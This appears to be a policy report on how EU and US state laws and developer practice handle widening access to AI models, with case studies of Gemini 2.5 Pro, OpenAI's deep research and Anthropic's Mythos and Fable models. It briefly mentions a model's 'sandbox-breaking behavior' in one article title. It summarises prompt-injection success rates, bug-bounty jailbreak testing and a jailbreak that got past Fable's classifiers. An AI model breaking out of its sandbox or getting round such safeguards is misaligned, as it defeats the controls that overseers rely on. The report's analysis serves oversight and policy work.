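"Making available" means supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" means doing this for the first time. If a developer sells access to 50 German companies in March and opens a free app to everyone in the EU in July, it places the model on the market in March. The July launch only makes the model available again. The definition sets no minimum number of users, so the developer may have to complete its main assessment while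 it still has few users.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples of placing a model on the market, including making it available "for the first time" through an API, a web chatbot or a mobile app. Each new channel is unlikely to count as a separate placing, because the Act defines placing on the market as a model's first release in the EU, though the list could be read differently. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

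The Commission also treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run onwards, including the provider's later versions. The provider must assess systemic risk throughout that time, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". The Commission doesn't list these decisions. Releasing a model to the public after a preview for vetted users could reasonably count as one, and a provider that did no review then might struggle to explain why.

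### What the Code of Practice adds

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail how providers can meet these duties. Providers may sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof.

Under the Code, a full assessment has four steps. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and determines whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Determining whether the risks are acceptable is close to a safeguards determination. Signatories must complete this process at least once before placing a model on the market, and again whenever they have to update their Model Report, which goes to the EU's AI Office. They can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

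Signatories also run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which can be based on, for example, user access, time, training compute, development stages, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer requests) or affordances (such as the tools the model can use). A developer could set a trigger at a million users, or at the point when it stops vetting users. But each signatory chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its framework, so another developer could rely on time and training compute alone.

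The duty to update the Model Report is more useful for later steps. It applies when a signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues give five examples:

- A condition that the developer had said would invalidate its justification has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance because it has new tools.
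- People use the model in materially different ways, or developers have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

Wider access isn't on the list, but it could fit the first or third example. The Code also treats staged access as a safeguard, including "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring". The Model Report must describe every safeguard and its limitations, so dropping one, such as vetting, could be grounds for an update. The rule requires an update after a material change, whether or not there is a launch, so it can also apply to growth between rollout steps.

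The timing requirement is weaker. Signatories should finish an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after they learn of the grounds for it. They have to finish before release only when the update results from a deliberate change to a model, and admitting new users doesn't change the model, at least in the ordinary sense of those words. A developer could therefore open a free tier in July, learn of the grounds for an update in August and complete the new assessment in October.

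Another commitment partly closes this gap. Signatories may make a model available only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, and "making available" covers later releases as well as the first. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding. So a developer that knows a free tier will overwhelm its reviewers should act before opening the tier instead of reassessing afterwards.

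OpenAI's six-monthly report updates, which exempt unchanged models, follow a rule in the Code. The Code also requires each company to review its framework every year and, as part of that review, to consider how it expects to make its models available over the next 12 months. A developer could use the review to decide in advance which stages of a rollout need a new assessment.

### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

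The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online services, whatever model they run on. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" once it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The service then has four months to comply with stricter rules. Of the laws covered here, only this one can impose new duties based on user numbers alone.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot with that status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly EU users over the six months to the end of March. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service"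 that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web to answer prompts. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

OpenAI must then assess and reduce risks from ChatGPT, including risks to minors, users' wellbeing, elections and public security. An outside auditor must check its compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue. Help with a weapon might count as a risk to public security, but most of the listed risks are more common harms than those in developers' safety frameworks.

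It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the assessment has to cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the new duties apply to its search function, and that the 159.1 million search users are only part of what matters. They expect the Commission to settle many of the open questions through its supervision over the coming months. Other assistants could also be designated, and Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* suggests that providers of any AI assistant with live web search should study the decision.

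A service comes under the stricter rules when it passes 45 million users, and growth from there to 159 million doesn't trigger them again. However, Article 34 of the Act requires very large services to assess their risks at least once a year, and before they deploy functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The yearly assessment can take account of growth. The duty to assess before deployment could apply if OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new ability to make purchases for its users, but it would be harder to apply to a cheaper subscription with the same functions.

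### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws cover "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Each requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. California's SB 53 is already in effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

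SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving each new customer access would meet this definition, but the reporting duty applies only if the model is new or substantially modified. SB 53 doesn't define "new", though few people would call a model new if subscribers had already had it for two months before free users got it.

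SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model is substantially modified. Elsewhere, the law groups "other material modifications" with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are both forms of further training. This suggests that a modification is a change to the model itself, so opening a free tier, selling in another state or launching an app wouldn't normally count.

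A later step can still require a report if the earlier steps weren't deployments. SB 53 doesn't count access as deployment if the developer gives it mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate the model. If 500 outside testers only look for faults, the first report is due when the developer admits subscribers. If 500 companies use a "preview" for their ordinary work, the report is due when the preview opens, even if they also send feedback.

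The report includes the model's supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to revise the report when only the audience changes, so the published version could still describe the model as intended for vetted companies after consumers have access. The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A careful developer would correct the old description even if the law didn't require it.

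California could also enforce a stricter rule if a developer adopted one. Large developers must comply with their published frameworks, which must cover how they review safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". The phrase doesn't include the word "new", so one could argue that giving consumers access is another decision to deploy. But a developer's framework could also require only one review, before the first release.

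If a developer promised a review before every new tier of access and then skipped one, it would break state law and could face a civil penalty. This makes the promise more credible, but also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to advise against making it. The developer could later remove the promise, although the company would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. It sets no similar schedule for models in public use, so a model could grow from 1 million to 100 million customers without the office getting regular summaries about the risks of that use.

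New York's law is similar. It requires a report for a new or substantially modified model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Large developers must explain in their frameworks when a modification is big enough to require disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. One difference is that an office in the state's financial regulator may adopt rules to implement the law, IRMI notes. The office could clarify what counts as a substantial modification, though it would have to stretch the term's meaning to include a larger audience.

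The RAISE Act applies to developers who make their models available in New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A developer that has kept a model out of the state could therefore come under the law when it releases the model there. It is unclear whether a model that Californians have used for a year would still be "new" in New York. This may matter little in practice, because the developer could probably reuse most of its Californian report.

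Illinois also requires a report for new and substantially modified models, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the law doesn't define "substantial". The Senate-passed version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, excludes access for research, as well as for development and evaluation, from what counts as deployment. So a large preview for university researchers might not count.

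### One model, three launches

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. In February 2027 it sells access to 50 US companies, including some in New York, for their ordinary work. In April it opens a chatbot to US consumers and gains 80 million users. In September it launches the chatbot in the EU and gains another 20 million. The model stays the same throughout.

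| Launch | California and New York | AI Act and Code of Practice | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 US companies | Transparency report | Nothing, unless a customer brings the model to the EU | Nothing |
| US consumers | Usually nothing | Nothing, unless a customer has already brought the model to the EU | Nothing, since only EU users count |
| EU consumers | Nothing | Full assessment and Model Report before launch | Nothing at 20 million users |

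The April launch adds four times as many people as the September one and extends access from selected companies to the general public. It probably adds the most risk, yet the developer needs neither a new report nor a new assessment. In September the developer has to complete the full European assessment, although by then it has months of evidence from US consumers. The developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and gives the AI Office its report by launch. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report by launch and the full one up to 15 business days later.

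These dates could change if one of the 50 companies builds the model into an accounting program and sells it in France in March. The Commission would then consider the model placed on the EU market that month. The developer would be its provider and would owe the full assessment six months earlier than planned. But if the developer had clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU, the company selling the program would be the provider and would take on the duties instead.

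The order of the launches matters too. If the developer had started with 50 companies in the EU, it would have made its full assessment for that launch. Opening the chatbot to 20 million EU consumers in September would then require a new assessment only if doing so undermined the reasons in the first report. Even then, the new assessment might not be required until after the September launch.

Suppose the developer finally adds a free tier in the EU, and the chatbot's search function reaches an average of 50 million monthly users there. The Commission could designate it under the Digital Services Act, but the stricter duties would start only months later. For ChatGPT, they begin about nine months after the end of the period over which OpenAI counted its users.

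## What did developers do when products moved to wider tiers, consumer apps and new regions?

In early 2025, before California passed SB 53, AI developers largely decided for themselves what to check when they widened access to a product. Within a few months, Google widened access to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro several times, and OpenAI did the same with its research tool, deep research. Between them, the two products moved from expensive to cheaper subscriptions, to free users, into Europe, and from a consumer app to an API. The companies published enough dates to show what accompanied most of these changes, but much less about how they decided to make them.

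### Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches free users in four days

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". In the Gemini app, only subscribers paying $19.99 a month could use it at first. Four days later, Google began opening it to everyone with a free account, which 9to5Google called rather unexpected. Google said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". According to TIME, the change made the model available to hundreds of millions of people.

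Google had not yet published a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A day later, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the delay by saying that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before the production launch, when it publishes the card.

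This explanation fit the subscriber launch better than the free rollout, which had removed the main limit on who could use the model in the app. In practice, Gemini 2.5 Pro was generally available by the end of March, although Google didn't label it that way until June. Under a framework that requires safeguards to be approved only before general availability, the late label could have delayed approval by more than two months.

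Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. On 28 April, it added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. TIME reports that these found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

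If those results were right, Google may have had little reason to make a second safeguards decision for free users. But outsiders couldn't read the evidence until a month after the free rollout. Publishing the results in late April also doesn't prove that Google had them in late March, so readers had to rely on its statement that it had tested the model before release.

In early May, Google replaced the model in the app with a newer version without telling users in the app. Days later, the app's label for the model changed from "experimental" to "preview", which Google told 9to5Google was just a name change. Google then revised the card to cover both the March and May versions. It revised the card again in June, when *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) listed the model as generally available. Google therefore revised the card when the model or its label changed, but it had not yet published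 one when the number of people with access grew most.

Google had also opened a paid preview for software developers by 16 April. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* cited strong demand and announced higher rate limits for paying customers, while the experimental version stayed free at lower limits. A customer who had used up the free allowance could now pay to send more requests to essentially the same model. The higher limits would help someone trying thousands of rewordings of a dangerous request as much as they would help an ordinary business.

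### The complaint from UK parliamentarians

In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI on 29 August 2025, sixty UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its safety promises. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to assess the risks of its most advanced models before deploying them and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in those assessments.

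PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google broke the spirit of the first promise by publishing its first safety report almost a month after release, and that it explicitly broke the second by not saying whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked.

The second argument is stronger. The first promise is about assessing a model, and Google said it had done that, so the late report doesn't show that the assessment was late. However, the same promise also includes considering outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, only after the 25 March release. The institute's findings could have informed the June decision on general availability, but not the March release.

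Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the institute. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the parliamentarians wanted more specific promises. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, publish safety evaluations on a set timeline, and name the outside testers and give the exact dates of their tests.

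The proposed definition would have settled the argument over the word "experimental", because anyone could buy a subscription on 25 March, which made the model publicly accessible that day. But much like the one-time rule, it does not require another assessment when a developer widens access to a model it has already deployed, as Google did when it admitted free users.

The request for testing dates would help more with later steps in a rollout. Suppose a developer's list showed that outside experts had attacked a model's safeguards for two weeks in early March and that nobody had done so since. Readers would know that the developer had relied on those tests when it opened the free tier, and they could ask whether the tests had assumed a small audience. They couldn't do this if the results had no dates.

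### Deep research moves to a cheaper subscription

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a report with citations. It originally ran on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month and could make up to 100 queries. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that the feature needed a lot of computing power. The company expected to admit subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan in about a month "if all safety checks continue to meet our release standards".

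OpenAI launched Deep Research without publishing a system card. The next day, it said that it had completed safety tests and governance reviews, that it had rated the underlying model Medium risk, and that it would publish a card when it widened access to Plus users. In *We’re in Deep Research*, Zvi Mowshowitz took OpenAI's position to be that this was a limited release and didn't really count.

OpenAI limited the Pro launch mostly by price, so anyone willing to pay $200 could join. A high price keeps the number of users down and may discourage casual misuse, but the developer learns little from it about what subscribers intend to do. Pro users therefore warranted less trust than 500 vetted testers would.

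OpenAI admitted Plus users on 25 February, 23 days after the launch, and published the card the same day. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) separates the work before the two steps to some extent:

- Before the Pro launch, OpenAI carried out safety tests, evaluations for catastrophic risk and governance reviews. It also tested the risks of web browsing, strengthened privacy protections and trained the model to resist malicious instructions on web pages.
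- Before the wider release, it had people probe the model further and ran more automated tests "for select risks", because its earlier testing had shown ways to improve its methods.

The card doesn't identify those select risks or separate the new results from the old ones. A reader can't tell, for instance, whether OpenAI measured resistance to malicious instructions before Pro users got access or in the three weeks after.

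Those results matter because web pages can attack any user, however trustworthy. In tests with text, attacks succeeded 1.5% to 4% of the time against a version without the added safeguards. Against the released version, four of the five kinds of attack never succeeded, and the fifth succeeded 0.5% of the time. In tests that included images, four of the five kinds again never succeeded. But OpenAI ran only 32 to 39 attacks of each of these four kinds, so by the rule of three, the true success rate for each could still have been as high as 8% or 9%. OpenAI acknowledged that real attacks might be more advanced than its tests and that some risk remained.

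Privacy risk also grows with the audience, and the person harmed may never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote 55 requests involving personal data by hand. A version without the safeguards followed OpenAI's privacy policy on 69% of them, and the released version on 96%. If one user in 10,000 wants to find a stranger's home address, growing from 100,000 users to 10 million raises the number of such users from 10 to 1,000, so the remaining failures matter much more.

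Plus users could make only 10 queries a month, according to The Decoder (2025), while the limit for Pro users rose to 120. If there were 20 Plus subscribers for every Pro subscriber, 21 times as many people would have access, but the maximum number of monthly queries would only roughly triple, from 100 to 320 for each Pro subscriber. The lower Plus quota reduced the extra load on OpenAI's reviewers and gave each user fewer attempts to get round the safeguards, but it did much less to address the greater variety of people and requests.

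The move to Plus looks more like a safeguards decision than the free rollout of Gemini 2.5 Pro does. OpenAI set a safety condition in advance, then ran more tests and published its findings when access widened. But it didn't publish the standards the feature had to meet for release, so nobody outside the company could tell what result would have delayed the launch. OpenAI also needed to limit demand for an expensive feature, so it might have waited a few weeks even without safety concerns.

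It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group met again before the Plus launch. According to the card, the group rated deep research Medium overall after reviewing the evaluations, but OpenAI had already announced a Medium rating on 3 February. The group may have made one determination for both tiers, with the later tests confirming it. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to deploy a model to any users if the model was rated Medium with safeguards in place.

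### A smaller model for free users, then the API

One part of the Medium rating depended on how OpenAI offered the feature. In a test of persuasive writing, deep research and the other models tested each had an 80% to 90% chance of producing a response that human judges would rate above a randomly chosen human one, according to the card. OpenAI still considered the feature "ill-suited to scaled persuasion campaigns" because it was slow, used a lot of computing power and had low rate limits. The company reasoned that someone running such a campaign would prefer a cheaper, faster and less verbose model.

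On 24 April, OpenAI introduced a cheaper version that usually wrote shorter answers. Free users got 5 queries a month, and Plus users went from 10 to 25, switching to the cheaper version once they had used up their allowance of the full one. This weakened two of the reasons OpenAI had given in February. Each account still had a low limit, but ten free accounts could produce 50 reports a month, twice as many as one Plus subscription. The change may have added little risk, because a serious propagandist would probably still have chosen an ordinary chatbot, which could write far more text. Even so, someone comparing the new tier with the February reasoning should have noticed the change.

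The light version of deep research offered to free users ran on a version of o4-mini, a smaller model than o3. OpenAI had published a joint system card for o3 and o4-mini eight days earlier, but its results might not all have applied to a version built for web research. The Decoder reported that the light version scored 45.6% on a test of finding hard-to-locate information online, slightly below the full version's 51.5% but far above the 28.3% scored by the ordinary o4-mini with browsing and a programming tool.

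When OpenAI announced the free version of Deep Research, it discussed quotas, cost and quality but didn't mention a condition like the one it had set for Plus users. It may have reasonably concluded that a weaker model with five queries a month raised no new concern, or it may have checked the new version's refusals without saying so. Engadget's *OpenAI's Deep Research tool is coming to free accounts* also focused mainly on how many queries each group of users would get.

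Deep research later moved from the consumer app to the API, the reverse of the usual order. OpenAI's *o4-mini-deep-research*, a page for software developers, lists a version dated 26 June 2025. API customers' rate limits rise automatically as they use and spend more, so the monthly quotas that had helped make deep research unsuitable for mass persuasion didn't apply to them. According to the page, customers also couldn't fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and the API's free tier had no access. A safeguards decision for this step would have had to be mainly about automated use.

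OpenAI was more formal when it gave the product new abilities. On 17 July, it launched ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with an earlier tool that could carry out tasks on websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published the same day, describes stronger controls that build on the earlier tool's. Web research can harm someone by giving them bad information, but an agent that acts on websites might also send a message or buy the wrong thing. A new system card therefore made sense even for subscribers who already had both tools.

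### Three days later in Europe

Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) couldn't use OpenAI's deep research when it launched. Computing's *OpenAI announces new AI agent for "deep research"* reported this the next day. OpenAI wrote only that it was "still working on" access for these regions. It opened the feature to these users on 5 February, three days after the American launch and almost three weeks before it published the system card.

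Three days is too short for much new safety testing, although OpenAI could have started earlier. The delay may have had more to do with legal checks or technical work. OpenAI announced no change to the safeguards for Europe, and its card doesn't break down results by language for refusals, privacy or malicious web pages. The missing results matter little for British users, but the launch also covered countries where many people would use the tool in Polish or Greek. A short delay doesn't protect these users by itself, but it can help if somebody uses the time to test the filters in their languages.

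### Which steps were decisions?

The last column of this table is an interpretation based on what the companies announced. Either company may have held reviews it never mentioned.

| Step in 2025 | What came with it | Reason or condition given | Apparent treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research: Pro users in Europe, 5 February | No announced change | None | Scheduling |
| Deep research: Pro to Plus, 25 February | More tests and a system card | Safety checks must meet release standards | Safeguards decision, or a check on an earlier one |
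| Gemini 2.5 Pro: subscribers to free users, 29 March | No model card yet | Reaching more people quickly | Scheduling |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: paid API preview, by 16 April | Higher rate limits and the first model card | Demand from software developers | Scheduling, with publication |
| Deep research: paid to free, 24 April | Smaller model and low quotas | Lower cost | Scheduling |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: general availability, June | Updated card and a longer report | End of the preview stages | Unclear |
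| Deep research: app to API, June | Limits that rise with spending | None on the model's page | Unclear |
| Deep research: new abilities as ChatGPT agent, 17 July | Stronger controls and a new system card | New ways to act on websites | Safeguards decision |

Only the move to Plus had a publicly stated safety condition. Developers produced safety documents more reliably for new functions and new labels than for new users, even though Gemini's free rollout reached hundreds of millions of people. This fits frameworks that start from what a model can do. It also means a safeguards decision could go out of date without any announcement, as OpenAI's reasoning about persuasion partly did.

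A developer may also publish no safety report because it considers the model unimportant. Nolan reports that OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. GPT-4.1's weaker results are a fair reason to expect few new dangerous abilities, but they don't show how well it refuses harmful requests. Without a report, outsiders also have no published safeguards to compare with those of a later launch in another product or to a wider group of users.

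Missing reports are weak evidence of missing reviews if a developer rarely publishes anything. Suppose a developer widens access 100 times, reviews its safeguards on 80 of those occasions and publishes something after 20 of the reviews. It would have reviewed its safeguards at 60 of the 80 steps without a publication (75%). If it had published after 72 of its 80 reviews, it would have reviewed only 8 of the 28 steps without a publication (29%). Google and OpenAI were closer to the first case in early 2025, so the lack of a new report for Gemini's free users or for deep research's free tier is poor evidence that nobody reviewed the safeguards.

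## How was access to the restricted models of 2026 widened?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each initially withheld a powerful model from the public because of safety concerns. Anthropic and OpenAI then gave more users access over days or months, and explained their reasons in more detail than developers had in early 2025. The US government took part in several of these decisions.

### Mythos Preview goes from 50 organisations to 200

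On 7 April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic worried the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Under Project Glasswing, a form of differential access, the first users would look for and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

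Government agencies soon wanted access to Mythos too. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the White House was discussing access with Anthropic in mid-April while also trying to blacklist the company as a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic then proposed expanding the group to 120 companies. The White House opposed the plan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that White House adviser David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". If computing power was the main objection, the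 dispute had little to do with whether the new companies could be trusted with the model.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the project, which was more than it had first proposed. They came from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Techzine, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the new users.

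Anthropic wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of close work with the US government and others, but it didn't explain how they had resolved the White House's objection. Its evidence was mainly about the benefits of access. The first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect over 100 million people. These are good reasons to give defenders the model, but they don't show how well the first 50 organisations had kept it away from people who shouldn't use it, which anyone making a safeguards decision for another 150 would need to consider.

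### One model becomes Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strict safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but with the cybersecurity ones still in place.

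Fable's most visible safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both products for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

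Anthropic published several kinds of evidence that Fable was ready for the public:

- Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak.
- Fable refused every harmful single request in one partner's cybersecurity test, including when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks.
- The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

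The institute's result was a reason for caution. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success is also compatible with one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of similar work. Anthropic accepted that it probably couldn't prevent all universal jailbreaks and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it could detect them before many people used them.

Without a dated record, it is hard to tell when Anthropic decided that these safeguards were sufficient. On 2 June it wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards that it had "yet to develop". A week later it considered its safeguards robust enough. It may have finished the last tests in between, or it may have been referring on 2 June to safeguards that would also let legitimate security work through. Fable's safeguards were deliberately crude because Anthropic preferred blocking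 some harmless requests to waiting for better classifiers.

Anthropic also staged Fable's release to subscribers, but it did so because computing power was limited. It planned to include Fable in subscriptions until 22 June and then charge extra for it until the company had enough capacity.

### Eighteen days offline

Fable 5's first release lasted three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control order that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

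The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but it and Anthropic described the finding very differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company also complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

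Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the finding, but others could check its later claim, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that less capable models had identified the same flaws. Anthropic also wrote that Fable had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every model it tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere. The government could still have reasonably worried that the same method would unlock more serious abilities, and a suspension would give it time to find out. But the order affected a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

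Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. DW put the number at more than 100.
- On 30 June it lifted the export controls, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported.
- On 1 July Anthropic made Fable available worldwide. The day before, it was still working with the government on restoring Mythos to its other partners, including those abroad.

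By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government had also tested the safeguards. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and new versions and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

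The return was therefore a new decision about the safeguards, and the government could block it. But if CAISI considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, the 18 days did more to show officials that the safeguards were good than to fix a serious weakness. Testing them before the launch could have avoided most of the disruption. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before 9 June, and it now promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with help from its staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

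Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. It proposed four measures: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on ease of use, because asking a model to fix code takes little skill. A shared scale wouldn't remove such disagreements, but if the parties had agreed beforehand which score justified a suspension, Anthropic and the government could have argued in June about whether the technique reached it.

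### Mythos reaches more defenders

In August Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 in another way, by using it in Claude Security for all customers on Claude's Enterprise plans. Claude Security scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person must approve each fix. These customers don't have to be Glasswing partners, but they can't give Mythos instructions of their own. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. It was also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

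The argument is convincing for a request such as "write an attack on this hospital", which a Claude Security customer cannot make. It is less convincing for finding flaws, because an attacker could benefit from a detailed list of the weaknesses in a popular open-source library even without the code to exploit them. Anthropic says the product scans code that customers own, so its safety depends partly on how well Anthropic checks ownership.

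Over the autumn Anthropic replaced individual invitations with applications. Its Cyber Verification Program previously relaxed safeguards only on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Security teams can now also apply for the newer Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and life scientists have a similar programme. Individuals such as independent researchers and volunteer software maintainers can apply for the basic tier of the cybersecurity programme.

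The most recent releases were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a third organisation tested the underlying model beforehand. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

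With fewer requests blocked, the public can do more with the model, so access widens even if no new users join. The drop could mean that Anthropic's classifiers have got better at recognising harmless requests or that they let more of the dangerous ones through. To tell which, a reader would need to know what share of a fixed set of attacks each version stopped. Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

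### How trusted access makes several deployments of one model

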